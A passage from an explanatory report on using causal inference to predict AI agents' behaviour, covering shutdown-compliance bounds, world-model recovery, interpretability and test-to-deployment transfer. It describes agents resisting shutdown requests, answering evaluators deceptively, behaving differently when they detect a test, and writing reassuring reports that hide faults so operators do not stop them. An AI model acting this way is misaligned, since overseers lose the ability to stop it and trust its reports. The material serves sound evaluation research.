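A more worrying possibility is that training has given the agent a different goal from the one the developers measured. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the system maximises its own notion of health, Y\*, instead of the recorded marker of recovery, Y. If nothing connects the two, the gap is unconstrained. The researchers assume that whenever the marker indicates health, the system's own notion does too with a probability of at least 0.9. This gives lower bounds of −0.64 and −0.82 without any assumption about how the two goals are related in the new environment.

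However, this kind of agreement can never make an agent predictable, because the lower bound, 0.9 × P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − 1, is always negative. The assumption covers only cases where Y is 1, so the system might regard every outcome of the other decision as a success, including those that the developers count as failures. An evaluator also needs agreement on failures. If at least 90% of the cases that the developers' marker labels as failures are also failures by the system's own notion, the bounds become less pessimistic, as the last row shows.

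| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 | Stopping over carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, maximises the measured utility | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.17 |
| Grounded to within 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.03 |
| Proxy goal, 90% agreement on successes | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.35 |
| Proxy goal, 90% agreement on successes and on failures | −0.46 | −0.82 | 0.05 |

For a shutdown request, agreement on failures is the harder part to establish. Developers mostly see cases in which the agent did what they wanted, so they have less evidence about whether it counts ignoring a request as a failure or as a success that happened to earn no reward.

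### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

The bounds are wide because an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals little about its world model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, assume instead that the evaluator knows what the agent does under a very large set of changes to its environment. They prove that if the agent does well under all these changes, its choices reveal a causal model of that environment.

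The proof uses a series of points at which the agent is indifferent between two choices. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a server will fail and earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 otherwise. The evaluator wants to know how likely a failure is when the backup power is off. They tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will switch the backup power off, and that otherwise an engineer will keep the server running whatever happens. When q is near 1, a good agent forecasts a failure. As q falls, the agent switches to forecasting no failure at the point where failure and no failure are equally likely. If it switches at q = 0.625, the chance of failure with the backup power off must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The evaluator then repeats the procedure with the backup power on. If the result is different, the backup power affects whether the server fails.

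Similar questions about the other variables reveal which of them affect which, and how strongly. The result requires several assumptions:

- The evaluator knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, as in forecasting or classification.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The evaluator knows the agent's policy under every mixture of local interventions, meaning changes that set or transform a variable without reference to the others. These include interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe.

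The recovered model is exact for almost all environments if the agent's policies are optimal. The exceptions include environments with a variable that affects only the spread of the utility and never its average, since such a variable makes no difference to the best decision. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. In the server example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch too early or too late, and the estimate could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. Weak causal links may also be missing from a model recovered from an agent with some regret. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, recovering causal models from simulated choices and measuring how the errors in the links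 and probabilities varied with regret.

Even an exact result covers only the interventional layer. It doesn't determine what would have happened in the same run if something had been different. An evaluator who recovered the medical system's full model in this way could predict its choice for patients on the second drug, but would know only a range for the harm the system believes it causes.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's goals

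Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules do not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. The agent is competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

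The choices of any such agent provably determine the probability of each transition from one state to another, within a known margin. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observing which one it pursues. For example, to learn how often pressing a button opens a valve, the evaluator could ask the agent to use its first action to bet on whether the valve will open more than k times in 100 presses, and then to press the button 100 times. A competent agent bets on the more likely result, so if its bet changes when k reaches 70, the probability is about 0.7.

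For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent is optimal for goals of up to 101 steps and a transition's probability P is 0.5, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.07. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require goals of about 5,000 steps. The error is larger relative to P when transitions are rare. With 101 steps and P = 0.01, it can be 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so a competent agent need not model rare transitions at all. This matters for safety because disasters are usually rare. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

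They tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the competence condition. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to achieve. So in a small environment, the method can work on agents that only perform well on average.

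### Do the recovered models help an evaluator?

These results are less useful for predicting behaviour in an untested situation than they first seem. Richens and Everitt's procedure requires the agent's policy under every local intervention, including the one that fixes blood pressure at 1, so an evaluator who has the required data has already seen which treatment the system chooses in that case. The competence assumption causes a similar problem, because someone who knows that an agent does nearly as well as possible at a known goal under every change already knows most of what a safety evaluation is meant to find out.

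Evaluators could describe each change to the agent, as with the backup power, instead of staging it, since a language model can respond to a description of almost any situation. But its response is evidence about a real situation only if it would act the same way there, and evaluation awareness gives reason to doubt this. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues do not use what AI systems say about their future behaviour, because it may not match what they do. An agent that wanted to mislead the evaluator could also answer as if it had a different world model, and the procedure would then recover that model.

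The models recovered by varying goals describe how the environment actually behaves, whereas the medical example concerned what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. Even then, the recovered model covers only the environment as it is. It doesn't show which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, and an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing this. Blood pressure and recovery may be two such variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

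The results are more useful for checking an agent's plans. An agent may know more about its environment than its overseers do, and a model extracted from its choices would let the overseers predict the consequences of what it proposes. Richens and colleagues see this as the main benefit for safety and note that the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. They leave methods that scale beyond small environments to future work.

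Predictions can improve even if the agent has not learned in every environment, because each additional environment it has learned in can tighten Bellot and colleagues' bounds. The most useful additions are environments where the conditions of the planned deployment are common.

### Do language models maximise expected utility?

All the bounds on the preference gap assume that the agent chooses whatever its world model rates highest, or nearly highest. This is a strong assumption because it requires the agent's choices to be consistent. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the same circumstances, no assignment of utilities fits its choices, so the preference gap has no meaning. Bellot and colleagues cite a theorem by Halpern and Piermont (2024) that a causal world model can represent the behaviour of any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. They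 acknowledge that some AI systems may not be this consistent.

Richens and colleagues state that most current systems do not satisfy strong axioms of this kind, citing 2024 studies by Raman and colleagues. Those studies are older than the models now in use, which may be more consistent. But some later findings also count against strict maximisation. In Aditya and Gerson's experiment, Kimi K2.5 added a warning for investors in 65% of runs with the same prompt. A strict maximiser would add it always or never, unless it was exactly indifferent. The threshold λ allows for this variation if the model regarded the two options as nearly equal.

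Sensitivity to irrelevant wording, such as the unpredictable effects of politeness that Meincke and colleagues found, is harder to accommodate. An evaluator can always preserve consistency by treating each wording as a separate context in which the model has different beliefs, but each context is then so rare that the bounds are too wide to rule anything out. Fitting a utility function and world model to behaviour also shows little by itself, since Richens and colleagues point out that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random.

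Reinforcement learning rewards choices that lead to high scores, so a well-trained agent should come to resemble a maximiser in its training environment, whatever happens inside it. The bounds, however, are meant for other environments, where this pressure does not apply. Developers may also train an agent to follow rules regardless of the consequences, such as always stopping on request. Bellot and colleagues note that such training would change the predictions. An agent that reliably followed this rule would stop when asked, even where the bounds do not determine whether it would prefer to.

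The negative results depend much less than the positive ones on the assumption that the agent is a perfectly consistent maximiser. If behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal what a consistent maximiser would do in another, it won't reveal more about an agent that might also be inconsistent. The positive results rule out some decisions for a maximiser, but an agent that sometimes departs from its own preferences could still make them. It could occasionally ignore an instruction to stop, as some models did in the shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues, even if its preference for stopping were large enough to satisfy the theorem.

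## What knowledge of the mechanisms adds

Bellot and colleagues' bounds are wide because they use only an agent's behaviour. A developer usually also has the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and knows something about the people and software the agent will work with.

### What the weights settle

An agent's weights, together with the code that runs them, specify how it responds, because they give the probability of every possible next token for any text. If two agents pass the same tests but would behave differently during a database migration, their weights must differ. A developer can find out which agent they have by giving it a transcript that places it in the middle of a migration.

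An outside tester can do the same through a commercial service, but a developer with the weights can learn more from each run. If the agent answers "yes" or "no" with a single token, one pass through the network gives the exact probability of a refusal. A tester who sees only the answers may need millions of them to find a one-in-a-million refusal. For longer answers, the probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every text that counts as a refusal, so in practice the developer has to sample answers too.

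Knowing the weights also makes universal claims easier to state precisely. Ibeling and Icard proved that no amount of data can verify that an agent never refuses. But the weights determine whether, for example, the agent gives "no" a probability below one in a million after every possible text of 20 tokens. Checking this claim is a problem of computation rather than identification. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such texts, too many to run. A proof could cover many inputs at once, but only if the network has enough regular structure to reason about.

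Analysing a model's weights cannot show which inputs it will receive. In the earlier example of long sessions, the same agent complied less often in deployment than in tests because more requests came late in a session. The weights alone also don't determine how a particular run would have gone after a different request, since that depends on the sampler's noise too.

### Explanations as simpler causal models

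A developer with the weights can also intervene inside the network by overwriting any of its activations (the numbers its units compute from the input) and letting the rest of the computation continue. This is a do-operation on an internal variable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how networks produce their outputs, rely heavily on such interventions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires explanations in this field to be causal and falsifiable.

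*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation of this kind as an algorithm with a few variables and a mapping that says which parts of the network hold each variable. The explanation is therefore a causal model of the network with far fewer variables than the network has. An explanation of a shutdown agent might have three variables: whether the sender seems authorised, whether stopping would lose work, and whether the agent complies. If this explanation is correct, it predicts the agent's response to many requests that nobody has tried.

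The usual test of such an explanation is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another. For example, a network might compute exclusive or, so that it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One explanation is that it computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. To test this, a researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, which gives 0, then runs it again on the same inputs but overwrites the activations that supposedly represent "both are 1" with those from a run on 0 and 0. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 1, as if at least one input were 1 but not both. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction.

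More than one explanation can be perfectly accurate. Other algorithms also compute exclusive or, such as checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on one small network and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and then interpreting them. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a function of two bits, and most of them are incompatible.

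The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. The researchers could not enumerate explanations for large networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

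### Results on language models

Those networks are tiny, and language models might be different. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) investigated this in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, Qwen3-1.7B answers "Scar". When Yavuz copied into this run the activations of 12 neurons from a run in which the model had to name the main character, it answered "Simba" instead. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

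Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. For the *Lion King* question, copying four neurons was enough to make the model prefer "Simba". Across three models, copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. A researcher who had found either subset could have presented it as the place where the model stores its intermediate answer. Yavuz also cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits that faithfully reproduce the same behaviour in large language models.

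Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an explanation can pass the usual checks and still be wrong about what information neurons hold. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons nevertheless held little information about the city. They had nearly the same values for every question, so replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. The experiments are small, with at most 11 *Lion King*-style questions per model, so the proportions are rough.

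The strength of a test also depends on which variable the researcher swaps. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examines a published explanation of how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". According to this explanation, some parts of the network suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining name to the output. Swapping the parts that copy the name had the predicted effect in 99.5% of cases, but swapping the parts that suppress the repeated name did so in only 64.5%. Additional training to concentrate the circuit (the parts of the network that perform this task) raised the 64.5% to 93%. Developers may therefore be able to make a network fit a simple explanation better, as well as search for an explanation that fits the network.

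### When the choice of explanation matters

A developer can find out how the agent responds to a particular input by running the agent on it, without needing an explanation. The choice between explanations matters when the developer uses one to predict responses to inputs nobody has tried.

Suppose one explanation is that a group of neurons represents whether the sender is authorised, and another is that it represents whether the message has the usual format. If every authorised message in the tests had the usual format, both explanations predict the same result whenever the neurons' values are swapped between test runs, but they predict different results for an authorised message in an unusual format. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that interchange interventions use only internal values that arise in the network's own runs, which makes them a weaker check than setting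 the variables to arbitrary values. If all the runs come from familiar situations, an explanation that passes has been tested only for those situations.

A developer with the weights can at least act on the disagreement by writing an authorised message in an unusual format and running the model on it. Khanzadeh and colleagues used the same strategy with image classifiers. Even an uncertain explanation is useful if it suggests which untested input to try next.

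Some ambiguities do not affect predictions. Methods that learn a system's variables from data may recover groups of variables without determining the order of the groups or the coordinates inside each one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, this ambiguity does not change the predicted effect of intervening on a whole group. However, the individual coordinates are not reliable targets for interventions.

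Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and this causes no practical trouble. The comparison is reassuring only if rival explanations of an agent also agree in the situations that matter, and passing the same tests does not guarantee that they will. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

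### Which counterfactuals a diagram makes testable

A developer who doesn't know the equations of a system may still know which variables affect which. A causal diagram records this with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a separate mark between two variables that share a hidden cause. Its information lies in what is missing, since every absent arrow rules out some models. Shpitser and Pearl worked out exactly which counterfactuals follow from such a diagram if the results of every possible experiment are available. Their procedure has four steps:

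1. Draw the diagram once for each world in the question. Connect all the copies to the same background factors, because a unit keeps its background factors in every world.
2. Merge copies that must have the same value, such as those of a variable that the change does not affect. Keep only the variables in the question and their causes.
3. Sort the variables into groups, putting two variables together if they share a hidden cause or if a chain of such links connects them.
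4. Look for a conflict, where one group requires the same cause to have two different values. This happens if two members need different settings of the cause, or if one member needs a setting that differs from the value observed for the cause within the group.

The counterfactual follows from experiments if and only if there is no conflict. An experiment can measure how often the members of a group take certain values together, but it can set each cause to only one value at a time.

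Suppose a company puts a filter between its operators and its agent. An operator sends a bare request to stop, a request with a reason, or a notice that someone has cancelled the task. The agent sees only the filter's label for the message, either "routine stop" or "priority stop". The hidden state of the work affects both which message the operator sends and whether the agent complies, but not the filter's mistakes.

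Suppose we want to know how often the agent would have complied after a cancellation notice, in runs where the operator actually sent a bare request. The message and the agent's response form one group because they share a hidden cause, and the label forms its own group. The response requires a value only for the label, and the label requires the message to be a cancellation notice. Neither group contains a conflict, so two experiments are enough to answer this.

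One experiment sends cancellation notices through the filter, which labels 90% of them as priority. The other records what operators choose to write, then sets the label at random. When operators write a bare request, the agent complies 95% of the time if the label is priority and 60% if it is routine. Weighting these rates by how often the filter gives cancellation notices each label yields a compliance rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%.

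If the filter is removed, the agent reads the message directly. The message and the response still form one group, but they now conflict, because the response requires the message to be a notice and the message itself is a bare request. The diagram and experiments therefore no longer determine the answer.

Suppose operators send each of three kinds of message a third of the time. The agent complies in 96% of the runs where they choose to send a notice, and in 80% of all runs when testers send one every time. In the runs where operators would have chosen another message, compliance with a notice must then average 72%. It could be 44% where they would have sent a bare request and 100% where they would have given a reason, or the other way round. With only two kinds of message, the earlier algebra would give the answer without a diagram.

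### Why a diagram cannot explain a refusal

The filter does not help if the question is also about the agent's response. Suppose the agent refused after a bare request, and the developer asks whether it would have complied after a cancellation notice. The label in the actual run and the label after a notice depend on the same unknown quirks of the filter, so they belong to one group. They conflict because the first requires the message to be a bare request and the second requires it to be a notice.

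Shpitser and Pearl prove that this always happens when one variable affects another, directly or through intermediate steps. A diagram therefore cannot settle whether a different request would have prevented a refusal, unless it rules out any effect of the request. The developer needs an assumption about the form of the equations, such as monotonicity or invertibility. Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments identify every counterfactual in linear models. Linearity might suit the time an agent takes to stop, but not a yes-or-no response.

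A diagram also encodes assumptions, and Yang and Bareinboim (2025) show in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that experiments can refute some of them more easily than others. For example, the missing arrow from the message to the agent's response can mean that changing the message while holding the label fixed leaves the compliance rate unchanged, which a test can refute. It can also be read as a stronger, counterfactual claim that changing the message would not alter the response in any run. An agent like model B, whose runs respond in opposite ways, could pass the test and still violate the stronger claim.

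Software can justify the stronger claim, because if the code passes the agent only the label, the message cannot affect the agent in any other way. The assumption about the filter's mistakes is harder to justify. Operators might write hastily when the work is going badly, and the filter might misread hasty messages. If so, the label would share a hidden cause with the message and the response, and even the answer of 91.5% would no longer follow.

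### Nested counterfactuals

A reason might raise compliance directly, or it might prompt the agent to check the sender's identity, after which it complies more readily. To separate these effects, we can ask how often the agent would comply if it got a reason but checked the sender only when it would have done so after a bare request. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value set for one variable is itself a potential response. Here are some invented test results:

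| | Runs with a check | Compliance after a check | Compliance without a check | Compliance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 40% | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| Request with a reason | 80% | 95% | 65% | 89% |

Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that one can always rewrite a nested counterfactual as a sum of ordinary ones. If M is 1 when the agent checks the sender and 0 when it does not, then

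P(Y_{1,M_0} = 1) = P(Y_{1,1} = 1, M_0 = 1) + P(Y_{1,0} = 1, M_0 = 0).

The first subscript of Y indicates whether the request has a reason, and the second whether the agent checks. If no hidden factor affects both the check and compliance, each term is the product of two rates that experiments can measure. The sum is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.6, or 77%. Of the 23 points by which a reason raises compliance, 11 are therefore a direct effect. If the company moved the identity check to a separate program that ignored the reason and checked as often as the agent does after a bare request, compliance with requests that give a reason would fall from 89% to 77%.

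If the kind of work affects both the check and compliance, and nobody records it, the two variables belong to one group. The nested counterfactual is then not identifiable, because it combines compliance under a request with a reason and the check under a bare request. Testers can fix this by recording the kind of work and doing the calculation separately for each kind. The algorithm of Correa and colleagues handles more complicated diagrams and any given collection of logs and experiments, and it fails to return a formula only when none exists.

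### Carrying results from tests to deployment

Diagrams can also represent differences between environments. A result is transportable from one environment to another if data from the first, together with whatever the developer knows about the second, determine its value in the second. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, describe such differences as soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with a different equation instead of a constant. Deployment is then the test environment with some equations replaced, and the developer has to specify which ones.

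In the simplest case, the only difference is how often each situation arises. If z stands for the situation and x for the request, then

compliance in deployment = sum over z of (compliance with x in tests of z) × (share of z in deployment).

The earlier figure of about 80% for a deployment with many late requests comes from this formula. The formula requires that the tests include every situation that arises in deployment, that the developer know how common each one is there, and that the agent comply at the same rate in tests and deployment when the recorded situation is the same.

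Knowing that the weights are unchanged only partly helps with this last condition. The same weights give the same response probabilities for the same complete input. But testers record only a summary of the input, and the agent may react to details missing from their records, including signs that it is being tested. If those details are more or less common in tests than in deployment, compliance can differ between the two even where the records match.

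When results do not carry over exactly, they may still give a range. If 10% of deployment is in situations that no test covered, and the agent complies with 98% of requests in the rest, overall compliance is between 88.2% and 98.2%. Park and Lee derive bounds for more complicated cases, including those where the experimenter cannot control some variables. A learning agent can use these bounds to discard actions that cannot be the best in its new environment, so it needs less trial and error there.

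### When the agent influences the request

A shutdown test normally begins with a tester sending a shutdown request. In deployment, a person decides whether to send one, and the agent can influence that decision through its reports and behaviour. A scripted request removes this mechanism from the test.

Suppose an agent complies with 98% of scripted requests to stop. If it reports its problems openly, operators ask it to stop in 90% of the runs that go wrong, so about 88% of the runs that go wrong end in a shutdown. If its reports hide the problems, operators ask in only 20% of those runs, and about 20% end in a shutdown. The test result is 98% in both cases. Even if it accurately predicts how the agent responds to real requests, it may reveal little about whether people can stop the agent when they need to.

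An agent's influence over requests can even raise its logged compliance rate. In the toy example, the agent complies with 90% of bare requests on routine work and 50% on urgent work. If operators sent 500 requests of each kind, it would comply with 700 of the 1,000, or 70%. Now suppose the agent writes reassuring reports that lead operators not to send 400 of the urgent requests. It complies with 500 of the remaining 600, so the logged rate rises to 83% even though there are 200 fewer shutdowns.

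To predict how often a failing run ends in a shutdown, a developer therefore also needs to know what the agent reports when something goes wrong and how operators respond to each kind of report. Tests with planted faults can show what the agent reports, and experiments with real operators can show how often each report leads them to ask for a stop. Combining these rates with the compliance rate assumes that operators in deployment would respond to the reports as they did in the experiments. It also assumes that, among runs with the same report, no unmeasured factor affects both the operator's decision and the agent's compliance. Urgency could easily affect both, so the developer should calculate the result separately for urgent and routine work.

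### Simulated users

Experiments with real operators are slow, so developers often use a language model to play the operator. In causal terms, this replaces the operator's decision mechanism with the model's. The results apply to real operators only if the simulated operator asks for a stop as often as they would, after each report the agent might give and in each kind of situation. Matching the average rate is not enough, because an agent that has learned to reassure people changes which reports they get.

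Training the simulator on logs does not guarantee this match. Suppose that in the logs, operators who get a reassuring report ask for a stop only 2% of the time, mostly because such reports usually come when the work is going well. A simulator that sees only the conversation will also ask for a stop in 2% of cases after a reassuring report, even when the agent is hiding a fault. Real operators might have noticed the fault on a dashboard and asked for a stop in 60% of those cases. The simulator reproduces what usually follows a reassuring report, but the test depends on what operators would do if the agent gave one during a fault. The simulator can also ask for a stop too often, if real operators are busy and skim reports that it reads in full.

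Existing measurements give only indirect evidence of how well simulated users match real ones. Unrealistic users may be one reason why the language models tested by Li and colleagues could often recognise evaluation transcripts, but the result does not show how much this contributed. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, every request had a fixed text, so the results do not depend on a simulated user. For the same reason, they cannot show whether an agent would have discouraged anyone from making the request.

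A developer can measure the mismatch between real and simulated operators by planting harmless faults in real work, randomly varying the reports operators get, and giving the same cases to the simulator. If real operators ask for a stop in 60% of cases after a reassuring report and simulated operators do so in 2%, the simulator is unsuitable for testing whether the agent can talk people out of stopping it. Close agreement would justify using the simulator for reports and faults like those in the experiment. It would be weaker evidence about persuasive messages that no operator in the experiment received, such as those a more capable agent might write.
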